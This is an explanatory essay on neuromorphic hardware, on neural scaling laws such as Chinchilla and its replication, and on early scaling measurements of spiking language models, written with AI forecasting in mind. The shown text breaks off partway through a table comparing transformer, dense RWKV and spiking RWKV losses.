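# Scaling laws for neuromorphic computing and what they imply for forecasts of advanced AI

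## What are neuromorphic computing and neural scaling laws?

Neuromorphic computing means designing computers on principles borrowed from nervous systems. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as modelling both chips and algorithms on the brain to create efficient neural networks. Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. They come from research on language models that run on conventional chips, and until 2026 neuromorphic computing had hardly any of its own. That gap matters for forecasting because, without such a formula, nobody can predict with much confidence how much a neuromorphic system would improve with a hundred times more computing power.

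The main argument for copying the brain is that it uses little energy. A conventional computer keeps its memory and processor in separate places, and moving numbers between them takes time and electricity. The brain also uses much of its energy for communication, but its total use is small. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, cite estimates that the brain's gray matter runs on about 3 watts, with about 1.67 watts used for communication and only about 0.05 watts for computation. Neuromorphic engineers try to get closer to those figures, mainly by putting memory next to or inside the circuits that need it and by sending fewer signals.

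### Three families of hardware

Digital spiking chips are the closest to ordinary electronics. They use standard transistors and memory, but spread the memory across the chip in small blocks beside the circuits that use it. They run spiking neural networks, in which each unit keeps an internal state over time and sends all-or-nothing pulses (spikes) instead of continuous values.

The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It goes back to Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg, timed the twitch, and concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a resistor and a capacitor: charge builds up with input and leaks away without it. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, turn this into an update rule for discrete time steps:

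U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − S[t−1]θ

Here U is the neuron's membrane potential, β is the fraction of it that survives from one step to the next, X is the input and W the weight on that input. The neuron spikes whenever U exceeds the threshold θ. S is 1 if the neuron spiked on the step before and 0 if it did not, so the last term knocks the potential down after each spike. With the example values that Eshraghian and colleagues use (β = 0.9, W = 0.5, θ = 1), a constant input of 1 and an empty neuron at the start, four steps look like this:

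| Step | Left over from before | Input | Reset | Potential U | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | no |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.355 | yes |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.72 | no |

A fifth step would bring the potential to 1.15 and set off another spike.

Spikes save energy in the circuits that receive them. An ordinary network multiplies every activation by a weight. When the activation is a spike, the multiplication is by 1, so the receiving circuit only has to look up the weight and add it. When there is no spike, the circuit can do nothing. The energy saved therefore depends on the firing rate, the fraction of units that spike at a given step, and a network that fires all the time saves little. Spikes also complicate training, because the jump at the threshold has no usable derivative and researchers have to substitute a smooth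 stand-in, the surrogate gradient.

Analog in-memory arrays give up digital arithmetic for the heaviest part of the work, which in a neural network is multiplying vectors by matrices. The core of such a system is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small programmable resistor at every crossing. Engineers store the weight matrix in the grid by setting the conductance G of each device (the inverse of its resistance) and apply the input vector as voltages on the rows. *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023) explains the rest with two laws of circuit theory. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is the voltage times the conductance, which is a multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column wire add up. The current at the end of column j is then

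I_j = Σ_i V_i G_ij

which is one entry of the product. Take a column with two devices of 10 and 30 microsiemens, and put 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 volts on the second. The devices pass 2 and 3 microamperes, and the wire carries 5. Nobody had to fetch a weight from anywhere.

All the columns produce their outputs at the same time. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) states as a theorem that, in the ideal case, the time does not grow with the size of the matrix. The number of devices does grow. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers use a pair of devices for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

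*Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (2023) traces the idea to a 1961 proposal by Steinbuch. Practical problems with real devices have mostly held it back. Typical designs, such as the one in *X-Former* (2023), need converters that turn digital inputs into voltages and the column currents back into digital numbers. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues warn that this conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. They add that no two devices behave quite alike and that stored weights drift over time, so engineers cannot train a network once and simply copy its weights from chip to chip.

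Machines that compute with physical dynamics go further still. Here the engineer builds a physical system that settles into the answer when left alone. In the coupled-oscillator machines that Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, review, information sits in the phase φ of each oscillator, meaning how far its cycle is shifted from a common reference. In the simplest case the phases follow the Kuramoto equation,

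dφ_i/dt = Σ_j J_ij sin(φ_j − φ_i)

where J_ij is the strength of the coupling between oscillators i and j. A positive coupling pulls two oscillators into step and a negative one pushes them half a cycle apart. In a large network many of these pulls conflict. The phases then slide downhill on an energy function until they come to rest in some valley, not always the deepest one. If the designer has chosen the couplings so that low energy corresponds to a good solution, the resting phases are the output. The oscillators themselves can be electronic circuits, superconducting junctions, magnetic devices or lasers.

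Much of this family exists only on paper or in simulation. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that the startup Unconventional AI had released an image generator, Un-0, which runs on a software simulation of oscillator hardware that nobody has built yet. The energy savings are also partial. *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) proposes a design in which oscillators carry out one operation of a language model. Only the settling of the oscillators saves energy, and the digital circuits before and after it use as much as before.

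The families overlap. Some mixed-signal chips, for instance, compute a neuron's internal state with analog circuits and send its spikes digitally.

### How a scaling law works

The scaling laws that forecasters use describe transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer first mixes information between positions in the sequence, using weights computed from the tokens themselves, in an operation called attention. It then passes each position through a small ordinary neural network. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

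The standard score for such a model is its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats, the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (adjustable weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary). They found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and training compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the parameter count cut the loss by about 5%, while the shape of the network had little effect on it.

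They also worked out a piece of bookkeeping that nearly everyone now uses. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, costs about twice that, so 4 more. Hence

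C ≈ 6ND

The approximation leaves out a part of attention that grows with the length of the text, but this part is small for large models with short contexts.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula that most later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

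E is the irreducible loss, the level that loss approaches as the model and its training data grow, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its model-size penalty is 0.083 nats and its data penalty is 0.163, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, used about the same compute but only 300 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.99 nats. The predicted losses differ by only 0.06 nats, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Small differences in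 loss therefore deserve attention, including when a spiking model trails a transformer by a few tenths of a nat.

Chinchilla did better because of how it split its compute budget between parameters and training tokens. At fixed C, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens. A split is compute-optimal when it gives the lowest loss for the budget. Setting the derivative of the loss formula to zero shows that this happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

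An IsoFLOP study looks for the same point by experiment. Researchers fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes, and give each one as many tokens as the budget allows, D = C/6N. The smallest models lack capacity and the largest see too little data, so the plot of final loss against model size is U-shaped. The researchers fit a parabola to this curve to find the best size, then repeat the process at other budgets. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how, as compute grows, the bottom of the curve moves towards larger models and falls towards the irreducible loss. A line through these minima on logarithmic axes gives the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOPs, and found that the best model size grows as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51, so when model size doubles, the amount of data should roughly double too.

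### When a law is good enough to forecast from

Almost any set of training runs will yield a curve. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one regime to another. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude past its own data a law stays accurate. There is therefore no official standard, but the history of the transformer laws suggests that a forecaster should ask for a fit over several orders of magnitude of compute, baselines trained in the same way, at least one successful prediction outside the fitted range, and an independent replication.

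The range of model sizes tested matters because slopes measured on small models can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues, most of whose models were much larger, concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. Their own results also curved somewhat, so the smallest runs pointed to different optimal sizes than the largest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises later studies that traced much of the disagreement to causes other than scale, such as whether to count the vocabulary parameters and how to tune the learning rate. The Chinchilla advice was robust in the paper's own tests.

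A loss figure means little without a baseline. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in a scaling law depend on the text and how it is tokenized, so a spiking model with a loss of 3.0 nats on one dataset could be better or worse than a transformer with a loss of 2.8 nats on another. Forecasters want the compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute one kind of model needs than another to reach the same loss. Measuring it requires a transformer trained on the same data and tuned as carefully as the spiking model.

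Chinchilla is the standard example of a successful scaling-law prediction. Gopher's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest in the IsoFLOP study, and the analysis put the optimal model size at that budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion. Chinchilla then beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation. This is much stronger evidence than a close fit within the range of the original data, because a formula with five free constants can fit many different patterns. It was only one success, though, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale.

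In a replication of the formula, *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a published figure and refitted the constants. The original constants fit the data poorly, and their error bars were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The causes were an optimizer that stopped too early and careless rounding. With the corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366), Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 nats, close to the 1.94 predicted with the original ones.

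The recommended split of compute between model size and data changes a great deal, however. At Chinchilla's size, the two sides of the optimality condition are 0.028 and 0.046 with the old constants, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more data. With the new constants, both sides are about 0.028, so the model was close to optimal. The old constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, and the new ones imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla had. A law can therefore get the loss roughly right and still mislead people about how to use their compute. Few published laws are easy to check this way. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 19 came with analysis code and 17 with the underlying scores or model checkpoints.

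### Three meanings of "neuromorphic scaling"

When transformer researchers talk about scaling, they nearly always mean how loss changes with compute. In neuromorphic computing, "scaling" has at least two other common uses, and progress in one sense does not imply progress in another.

In the older sense, scale means the size of the machine. Kudithipudi and colleagues plot the field's history by neuron count, from a single unit around 1960 to more than five billion in a recently announced system. They say this is only one dimension of scale, and they use "at scale" to mean that a whole system works at the size, speed and energy that real tasks demand. A neuron count, a bit like a transistor count, measures how large a network the machine can hold but doesn't show whether anyone can train a useful one to run on it.

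A neuromorphic system could have a scaling law like the transformer's, in the sense that its loss improves with more compute. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, fitted the first IsoFLOP law for a spiking language model. Researchers can do such work without a neuromorphic chip by simulating spikes on conventional processors, so a good curve doesn't prove that energy was saved. The unit of compute is also awkward, because C counts floating-point operations, and a chip that only adds up weights when spikes arrive, or a crossbar that gets its products from Ohm's law, may perform few of those.

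Hardware engineers often mean a third thing by scaling, which is how fast energy use grows as a system gets bigger. Katti and colleagues argue that the energy needed to move data in a conventional machine rises roughly with the cube of system size. With memory distributed beside the computing circuits, or with flat crossbars, it rises with the square. With memory stacked in three dimensions, the exponent could approach 1.5. A tenfold increase in size would then raise energy use about 1,000-fold in a conventional machine, 100-fold with nearby memory and 32-fold with stacked memory. These are growth rates rather than measurements of energy use, so they don't show which machine uses less energy at a particular size. The stacked figure also holds only if signals stay sparse enough to keep the chip from overheating.

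Forecasters need to consider loss and energy together. Suppose a spiking model takes five times as much training compute as a transformer to reach the same loss. Training it would use half as much electricity if its hardware used a tenth of the energy per operation, but about 1.7 times as much if its hardware used a third.

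## Why did spiking and analog systems go so long without scaling laws?

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law for transformers in 2020. Saunders and colleagues fitted the first IsoFLOP law for a spiking language model in October 2026. In the meantime, spiking networks were hard to train, slow to simulate and awkward to compare with other models, and results from one neuromorphic device often didn't carry over to another. Many people building these systems also had little use for a scaling law, because they wanted chips for small, low-power devices.

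### Training networks that spike

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which runs the network forward, measures the error at the output, and then works backward through the layers with the chain rule to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. This requires a derivative at every step, but the derivative of a spike is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold. The chain rule multiplies these derivatives together, so a zero at one neuron stops the learning signal from reaching earlier layers through that neuron.

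Surrogate gradients replace the missing derivative only on the backward pass, so the neuron still spikes as usual on the forward pass. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SpikeGPT*, used the slope of an arctangent curve:

σ′(x) = α / (2(1 + (παx/2)²))

Here x is the distance between the membrane potential and the threshold, and α controls how quickly the slope falls off. If α is 2, the slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.29 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.09 at a distance of 1. The resulting gradient is only an approximation. Researchers choose the shape of the curve because it trains well, and no biological mechanism dictates it, as Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) point out in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how different kinds of neural networks compute and learn.

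A neuron far from its threshold gets almost no learning signal. In a deep network, many neurons can end up so far below it that they stop firing and then stop learning. *SpikingLM*, a 2026 paper on spiking language models, treats these dead neurons as one of two main obstacles and rescales the neurons' inputs to keep them active. Zhu and colleagues mention another difficulty, that a spike can pass only one bit to the next layer.

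Spiking networks also take more memory and computation to train because they run over several time steps. A neuron's potential depends on its potential at the previous step, so the error has to be passed back through the time steps as well as the layers. This method, called backpropagation through time, treats each time step as another copy of the network and stores every neuron's state at every step until the backward pass reaches it. A network that runs for four time steps per input therefore needs roughly four times as much memory for these states as an ordinary network of the same size, and about four times as much computation. Zhu and colleagues considered this impractical for language models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

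Some methods reduce the computation needed to train spiking networks. In SpikeGPT, each token of text is one time step, so the model needs no extra time dimension. For this, Zhu and colleagues had to replace attention with a spiking version of RWKV, a recurrent architecture that can read text one token at a time. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from 2024 in which a neuron emits a whole number, such as 3, in a single training step. On a neuromorphic chip, the same neuron would send three spikes over four steps.

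Even so, spiking language models often trained badly or not at all. BERT, a standard transformer for understanding text, averages 79.6% on GLUE, a set of eight language tests. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare it with a version built from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. That version averaged 34.6% and scored zero on three of the eight tests. They also tried to pretrain a text generator using a form of attention that works in spiking image models, but the training never converged. To fit a scaling law, researchers need a dozen or more runs that all train properly, because otherwise they can't tell the effect of size from the effect of a failed run.

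Spiking image models did better. Al Mubasher and Awad cite QKFormer, a 2024 spiking transformer with 65 million parameters. It correctly classified 85.65% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories, which is comparable to the accuracy of a modest conventional transformer. So surrogate gradients can train good networks, but for a long time they did so mainly on images, while most work on scaling laws was about language.

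### The record of local learning rules

Some researchers hoped to do without backpropagation, which has to send detailed error signals back through every layer using the same weights as the forward pass. The brain has no known way of doing that. A local learning rule changes each connection using only nearby signals, which would suit a chip whose memory is spread among its circuits. Researchers have tested both strictly local rules and looser alternatives that still send some kind of error signal through the network. For years, both kinds did well on small problems and poorly on large ones.

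*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) was the first study to test several biologically motivated alternatives to backpropagation on ImageNet. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights. Target propagation trains a second set of connections, which give each layer a target. Some versions of both came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, in the network they used, backpropagation misclassified 71.43% of the images, feedback alignment 93.08%, and the best version of target propagation 98.34%. Random guessing would misclassify 99.9%. Bartunov and colleagues cautioned that researchers had spent years adapting network designs to backpropagation, and that the alternatives might improve with similar effort.

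Four years later, Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, fitted the first scaling laws for an alternative to backpropagation. They chose direct feedback alignment, which sends a random projection of the output error straight to each layer, so all layers can update at once. They trained transformers of 57 million to 509 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens of English text, and fitted loss as a power of training compute. The exponent was −0.071 for backpropagation and −0.040 for direct feedback alignment. Ten times more compute would therefore reduce loss by about 15% with backpropagation and about 9% with direct feedback alignment.

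Direct feedback alignment saves some computation, so Filipovich and colleagues also considered a case very favorable to it, in which special hardware did all the work of the backward pass and the weight updates, and none of that work counted toward training compute. This would cut training compute from 6ND to 2ND. Even then, backpropagation gave a lower loss at every compute budget. The study covered only one alternative to backpropagation and about one order of magnitude in model size, and it did not tune everything that later scaling studies tune. But the gap was large and grew with scale, which gave people a good reason not to put more resources into this method.

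The newer results on images are much better, especially for equilibrium propagation. This method works with systems that settle into a state of low energy, such as the coupled oscillators described earlier, and it trains them by comparing two of these resting states. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, describe the version that worked best. The input stays fixed while a small force of strength β pulls the output towards the correct answer, and the system settles. Then the force pushes the output away from the answer, and the system settles again. If F is the total energy, including the energy of this force, and θ is a weight, then the gradient of the error is approximately

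(1/2β) × [∂F/∂θ (pulled towards) − ∂F/∂θ (pushed away)]

The approximation becomes exact as β shrinks to zero. The method is attractive for analog hardware because the circuit would settle physically, and each device would only have to compare its own condition in the two states.

Kerjan and colleagues used equilibrium propagation to train a predictive coding network, a model from neuroscience in which each layer predicts the activity of the next. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. When they trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet, the correct category was missing from its top five guesses for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation. On smaller problems, with a five-layer network, the two methods performed almost equally well. This is strong evidence that equilibrium propagation can work at this scale, but the experiment ran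 entirely on GPUs, and Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether hardware could run such a network efficiently. *PotentialEP* (October 2026) has since applied the method to generative models of small images, using CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide.

The table shows how often each method's first guess was wrong on ImageNet. The figures for feedback alignment come from Bartunov and colleagues, those for equilibrium propagation from Kerjan and colleagues, and the rest from Al Mubasher and Awad's survey. Weight Mirror is a variant of feedback alignment that trains the feedback weights to match the forward weights. Forward-Forward trains each layer separately to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data.

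| Method | Error | Error with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment (2018) | 93.1% | 71.4% |
| Weight Mirror (2019) | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Forward-Forward (2025) | 73.8% | 23.8% |
| Equilibrium propagation (2026) | 33.8% | 32.4% |

Weight Mirror comes closest to matching backpropagation's performance, but it is also the most similar in how it works, since it still sends an error signal back through the network. Forward-Forward, which doesn't send one, is far behind. Al Mubasher and Awad also find that the largest successes across the field come from methods that use gradients or something close to them. They would revise this conclusion if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet, or on a GPT-class language model, with comparable training compute. Kerjan and colleagues' result with equilibrium propagation, which the survey doesn't include, wouldn't meet that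 standard because it took 12 times as long as backpropagation and Al Mubasher and Awad class equilibrium propagation as a gradient method.

Evolution strategies train a network without derivatives. The computer makes many copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, tests each copy, and moves the weights in the direction of the changes that did best. In principle this suits spiking and analog systems, since it only requires running the network forward. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a small recurrent language model, with six layers and 8-bit integer weights, that learned this way to predict text one character at a time. Large populations of copies were critical, and a population of two did significantly worse on the same data.

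### Slow simulation

Researchers usually train spiking networks on GPUs, which gain little from sparse spikes. A GPU is fast because it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers in parallel. If 80% of a layer's neurons are silent, an ordinary matrix multiplication still processes their zeros. Al Mubasher and Awad connect this to the "hardware lottery", the idea that a method can succeed because it suits the machines people already have. Zhu and colleagues estimate that SpikeGPT would need 32.2 times fewer operations on a neuromorphic chip that skips silent neurons, but those savings don't apply when training it on a GPU.

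Physics-based systems can be even slower to simulate, because the computer has to work out how the system settles for every batch of training data. Kerjan and colleagues' ImageNet run took 18 days on one GPU, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. At that speed, a study with fifty runs would take almost two and a half years on one GPU, compared with 75 days with backpropagation. They think better software could speed up their code. But they also chose a relatively easy case, since a predictive coding network can find its first resting state in a single forward pass, which simulated resistor or oscillator networks can't do.

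The cost of computing doesn't explain the whole delay for spiking language models. The 19 spiking runs in Saunders and colleagues' main grid used about 7×10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, roughly 1/8,000 of the compute used for Chinchilla. A university group could have afforded that years earlier.

### No agreed unit of cost

A scaling law relates performance to a measure of scale, which for transformers is usually training compute in FLOPs. For spiking networks, the choice of unit can reverse the result of a comparison.

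An ordinary network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs a million multiplications and a million additions, or 2 million FLOPs. A spiking version that runs for four time steps on a GPU does this four times, for a total of 8 million FLOPs. On a neuromorphic chip that computes only when a spike arrives, a firing rate of 0.2 means that each time step uses a fifth of the million connections, which makes 800,000 additions over the four steps. Engineers call each such use of a connection a synaptic operation. The spiking layer therefore uses four times as many FLOPs as the ordinary one but 20% fewer synaptic operations, if each of the ordinary layer's connections counts as one operation. The number of joules depends on the chip and on how much energy it uses to move data.

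Time steps also make scaling laws harder to fit, because neither the standard formula for loss nor 6ND takes them into account. When Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested one of their models with two, four and eight time steps, its average GLUE score rose from 62.3% to 65.7% to 67.4% with no added parameters. Anyone fitting a law has to fix the number of steps, add a term for it, or use a design like SpikeGPT's, in which each token is one step.

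NeuroBench, a benchmark built by a large group of university and industry researchers, is the best-known attempt to standardise such measurements. It has one track for algorithms, which researchers can test on any computer, and another for complete systems, where they measure speed and energy on the hardware itself. For algorithms, they report accuracy, memory use, the share of connections and activations that are zero, and the number of synaptic operations. They count multiplications and additions separately because an addition uses less energy. The first tasks included learning new spoken keywords from a few examples, detecting objects with event cameras (which record only changes in a scene), and predicting a monkey's movements from its brain signals.

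NeuroBench makes it easier to compare two trained networks, but its measures leave out the resources used to train them, and its first set of tasks did not include language modelling. Two groups could both follow NeuroBench carefully and still have no common way to plot loss against training compute.

### Different devices and different goals

Neuromorphic researchers have rarely been able to move a model from one chip to another and expect nearly the same loss, as transformer researchers can with different brands of GPU. In 2017, IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* described a field in which each research group had its own chip design. IBM's TrueNorth, for instance, generated spikes in custom circuits, while the SpiNNaker project in Manchester generated them in software on ordinary ARM processors. Brian Van Essen of Lawrence Livermore National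 Laboratory said his group had run neural networks on TrueNorth, but that picking a suitable network and moving it to the chip was still "a challenge".

Drift and mismatch between devices make this even harder with analog chips. The constants in a scaling law fitted on one analog chip will partly reflect that chip's noise and precision, so a better chip could have a different curve. Researchers have demonstrated equilibrium propagation and related methods on resistor networks, memristor networks (whose resistors keep a programmed value), elastic networks and a D-Wave machine, but only at very small scales, as Kerjan and colleagues note. Many of these systems also have no direct equivalent among ordinary neural networks, so results from transformers or image models are little help in predicting how they should scale. Kerjan and colleagues suspect that this lack of an equivalent is now the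 bigger problem, and that physical systems are hard to scale up more because of the systems themselves than because of equilibrium propagation.

Many researchers were also trying to solve a different problem. Someone designing a chip that listens for a wake word has a fixed task and a tiny power budget. They want the network that uses the least energy while being accurate enough, and they don't need to know how it would perform with a hundred times more training compute. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2017 that much of the field hoped to supply efficient chips for running deep learning, first in server farms and later in phones and other small devices. In 2026, *SpikingLM* still targets low-power devices, even though it is a language model.

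The field was also small. Its main conference in 2017 drew a few hundred people, while deep learning meetings drew many thousands. TrueNorth had a little over 130 users. Steve Furber, who led SpiNNaker, told IEEE Spectrum that all neuromorphic systems had fairly small user bases and required specialised knowledge. Neuromorphic researchers mostly lacked the shared software, interchangeable hardware and companies willing to pay for hundreds of training runs that transformer researchers had.

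### Earlier results that looked like scaling

Several spiking language models appeared before October 2026, some of them quite large, but a line drawn through them on one graph wouldn't mean much.

SpikeGPT came in two sizes, 46 million and 216 million parameters. Zhu and colleagues say the larger one was the biggest spiking network trained by backpropagation at the time, with three times as many parameters as the previous largest. Two sizes can show that a bigger model does better, but they can't establish a scaling law, because many different curves fit two points. Saunders and colleagues also say that SpikeGPT's training fell far below the range where researchers study compute-optimal behaviour.

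SpikeLLM has 7 billion parameters, but it is a conversion of an existing model. According to Zhou, Guo and colleagues, it inherits most of its design from LLaMA, Meta's family of conventional language models, and keeps several parts that don't use spikes. SpikingBrain, a family of large spiking models from 2025, also started from a pretrained dense model. Conversion may well be a sensible way to get a useful spiking model, but most of the resulting model's ability comes from compute spent training an ordinary transformer. This hides how much compute a spiking model needs to reach a given performance, which is the most important number for a scaling law. The performance of a converted model with 7 billion parameters is therefore poor evidence of how a spiking model of that size would perform if trained from scratch.

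The two studies from April 2026 did train models from scratch. Each has a section on scaling that compares a model of 0.4 billion parameters with one of 1.0 billion, both trained on 0.1 billion tokens. With the larger model, average accuracy on five question-answering tests rose from 29.4% to 29.8% in the study of adaptive neurons and from 28.4% to 29.0% in the winner-take-all study.

These differences are tiny, and the scores are close to chance. Four of the five tests are multiple-choice, usually with four options, and the fifth has yes/no questions, so guessing would average about 30%. Zhou and colleagues compare their adaptive-neuron spiking model with a conventional model of 1.5 billion parameters trained in the same way, which averaged 33.2%. The conventional model's whole lead came from the yes/no test, and the spiking model was slightly ahead on the other four. Accuracy this close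 to chance is a poor measure of progress, and loss would have been more informative.

Adding data helped more than adding parameters. Training the 1.0-billion-parameter models on 0.5 billion tokens instead of 0.1 billion raised the average from 29.8% to 35.5% in the adaptive-neuron study and from 29.0% to 31.9% in the winner-take-all study. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that their models can benefit from larger-scale pretraining. That may be true, but even the longer runs used only half a token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla, and any model trained on so little data would gain a lot from more.

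The corrected Chinchilla constants give a rough estimate of the effects of model size and training data, although they come from models that saw far more text. For a comparable transformer, going from 0.4 to 1.0 billion parameters would cut the predicted loss by about 0.13 nats, while going from 0.1 to 0.5 billion training tokens would cut it by about 1.1 nats, roughly eight times as much. An ordinary transformer would probably have shown the same pattern, so we can learn very little from these comparisons about how spiking itself affects scaling.

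## What do the first scaling measurements of spiking language models show?

The loss of the spiking language models that Saunders and colleagues trained falls smoothly with compute, as it does for transformers, but stays well above the transformer's. At the largest budget where they trained all the baselines, a transformer could have reached the spiking model's loss with about a fourteenth of the compute. The part of the gap caused by spikes shrinks with scale in their data. They report that it shrinks steadily, but it probably doesn't.

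### The models and the fit

The models belong to the SpikeGPT family, with an RWKV backbone and binary spikes. Each token is a single time step, so the usual 6ND estimate of training compute applies with little adjustment. Saunders and colleagues varied the network's width (the length of the vector that represents each token) from 384 to 1,536 and trained on FineWeb-EDU, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. They used compute budgets of 3×10¹⁷, 10¹⁸, 3×10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The largest is close to the smallest budget in the Chinchilla study.

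Saunders and colleagues looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget C, and found that the best size grows as C^0.556. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 3.6 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as much text. The Chinchilla advice was to increase both about 3.2 times. Saunders and colleagues conclude that spiking doesn't change how to divide compute between parameters and data.

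That seems right, but we can't conclude much from the difference between 0.556 and 0.5, partly because the exponent depends on which parameters are counted. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table that turns tokens into vectors would have 19 million weights at width 384 and 77 million at width 1,536, a fourfold increase. The weights inside the layers grow at least with the square of the width, so they would increase at least sixteenfold. Counting the table therefore makes small models look relatively bigger, so total size grows more slowly with compute and the exponent is lower than it would be without the table. At these small sizes, that choice alone could move the exponent by several hundredths.

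Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the IsoFLOP method of fitting parabolas gives biased answers even on simulated data with no noise, because the true curves aren't parabolas. The bias grows when the tested sizes aren't centered on the best one, or when loss responds differently to parameters than to data. When they reanalyzed Meta's published runs for Llama 3, the parabola fits put the best number of training tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the whole loss formula. Saunders and colleagues had 19 spiking runs, or about five per compute budget, which gave them only four best sizes from which to estimate the exponent.

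Misjudging the best model size wastes relatively little compute, because the bottom of an IsoFLOP curve is fairly flat. The mistake with Llama 3 would have wasted 6.5% of the training compute. Such errors are therefore a poor explanation for a 14-fold gap.

The best evidence for the fit is a test outside its range. Saunders and colleagues trained one spiking model with 10²⁰ FLOPs, ten times the largest budget in their main grid. The fit predicted a loss of 2.74 nats, and the model reached 2.76. At the rate loss was falling, closing that gap would take about a sixth more compute. This is a good result for a law fitted to so few runs, but Chinchilla was a much harder test because it used nearly 200 times the largest budget in its IsoFLOP study.

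### How much of the gap comes from spikes?

SpikeGPT differs from a transformer in two ways, since it adds spikes and replaces attention with RWKV, so comparing the two directly would mix the effects of both changes. To separate them, Saunders and colleagues trained transformers, spiking RWKV networks and RWKV networks without spikes (the "dense" version) on the same data and in the same way. The extra loss of dense RWKV over a transformer at equal compute measures the effect of replacing attention, and the extra loss of spiking RWKV over dense RWKV measures the effect of adding spikes.

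The losses at the three larger budgets, in nats, are roughly as follows. Some were calculated from the gaps the study reports, so the last digit is approximate.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Transformer | Dense RWKV | Spiking RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.02 | 3.18 | 3.44 or 3.48 |
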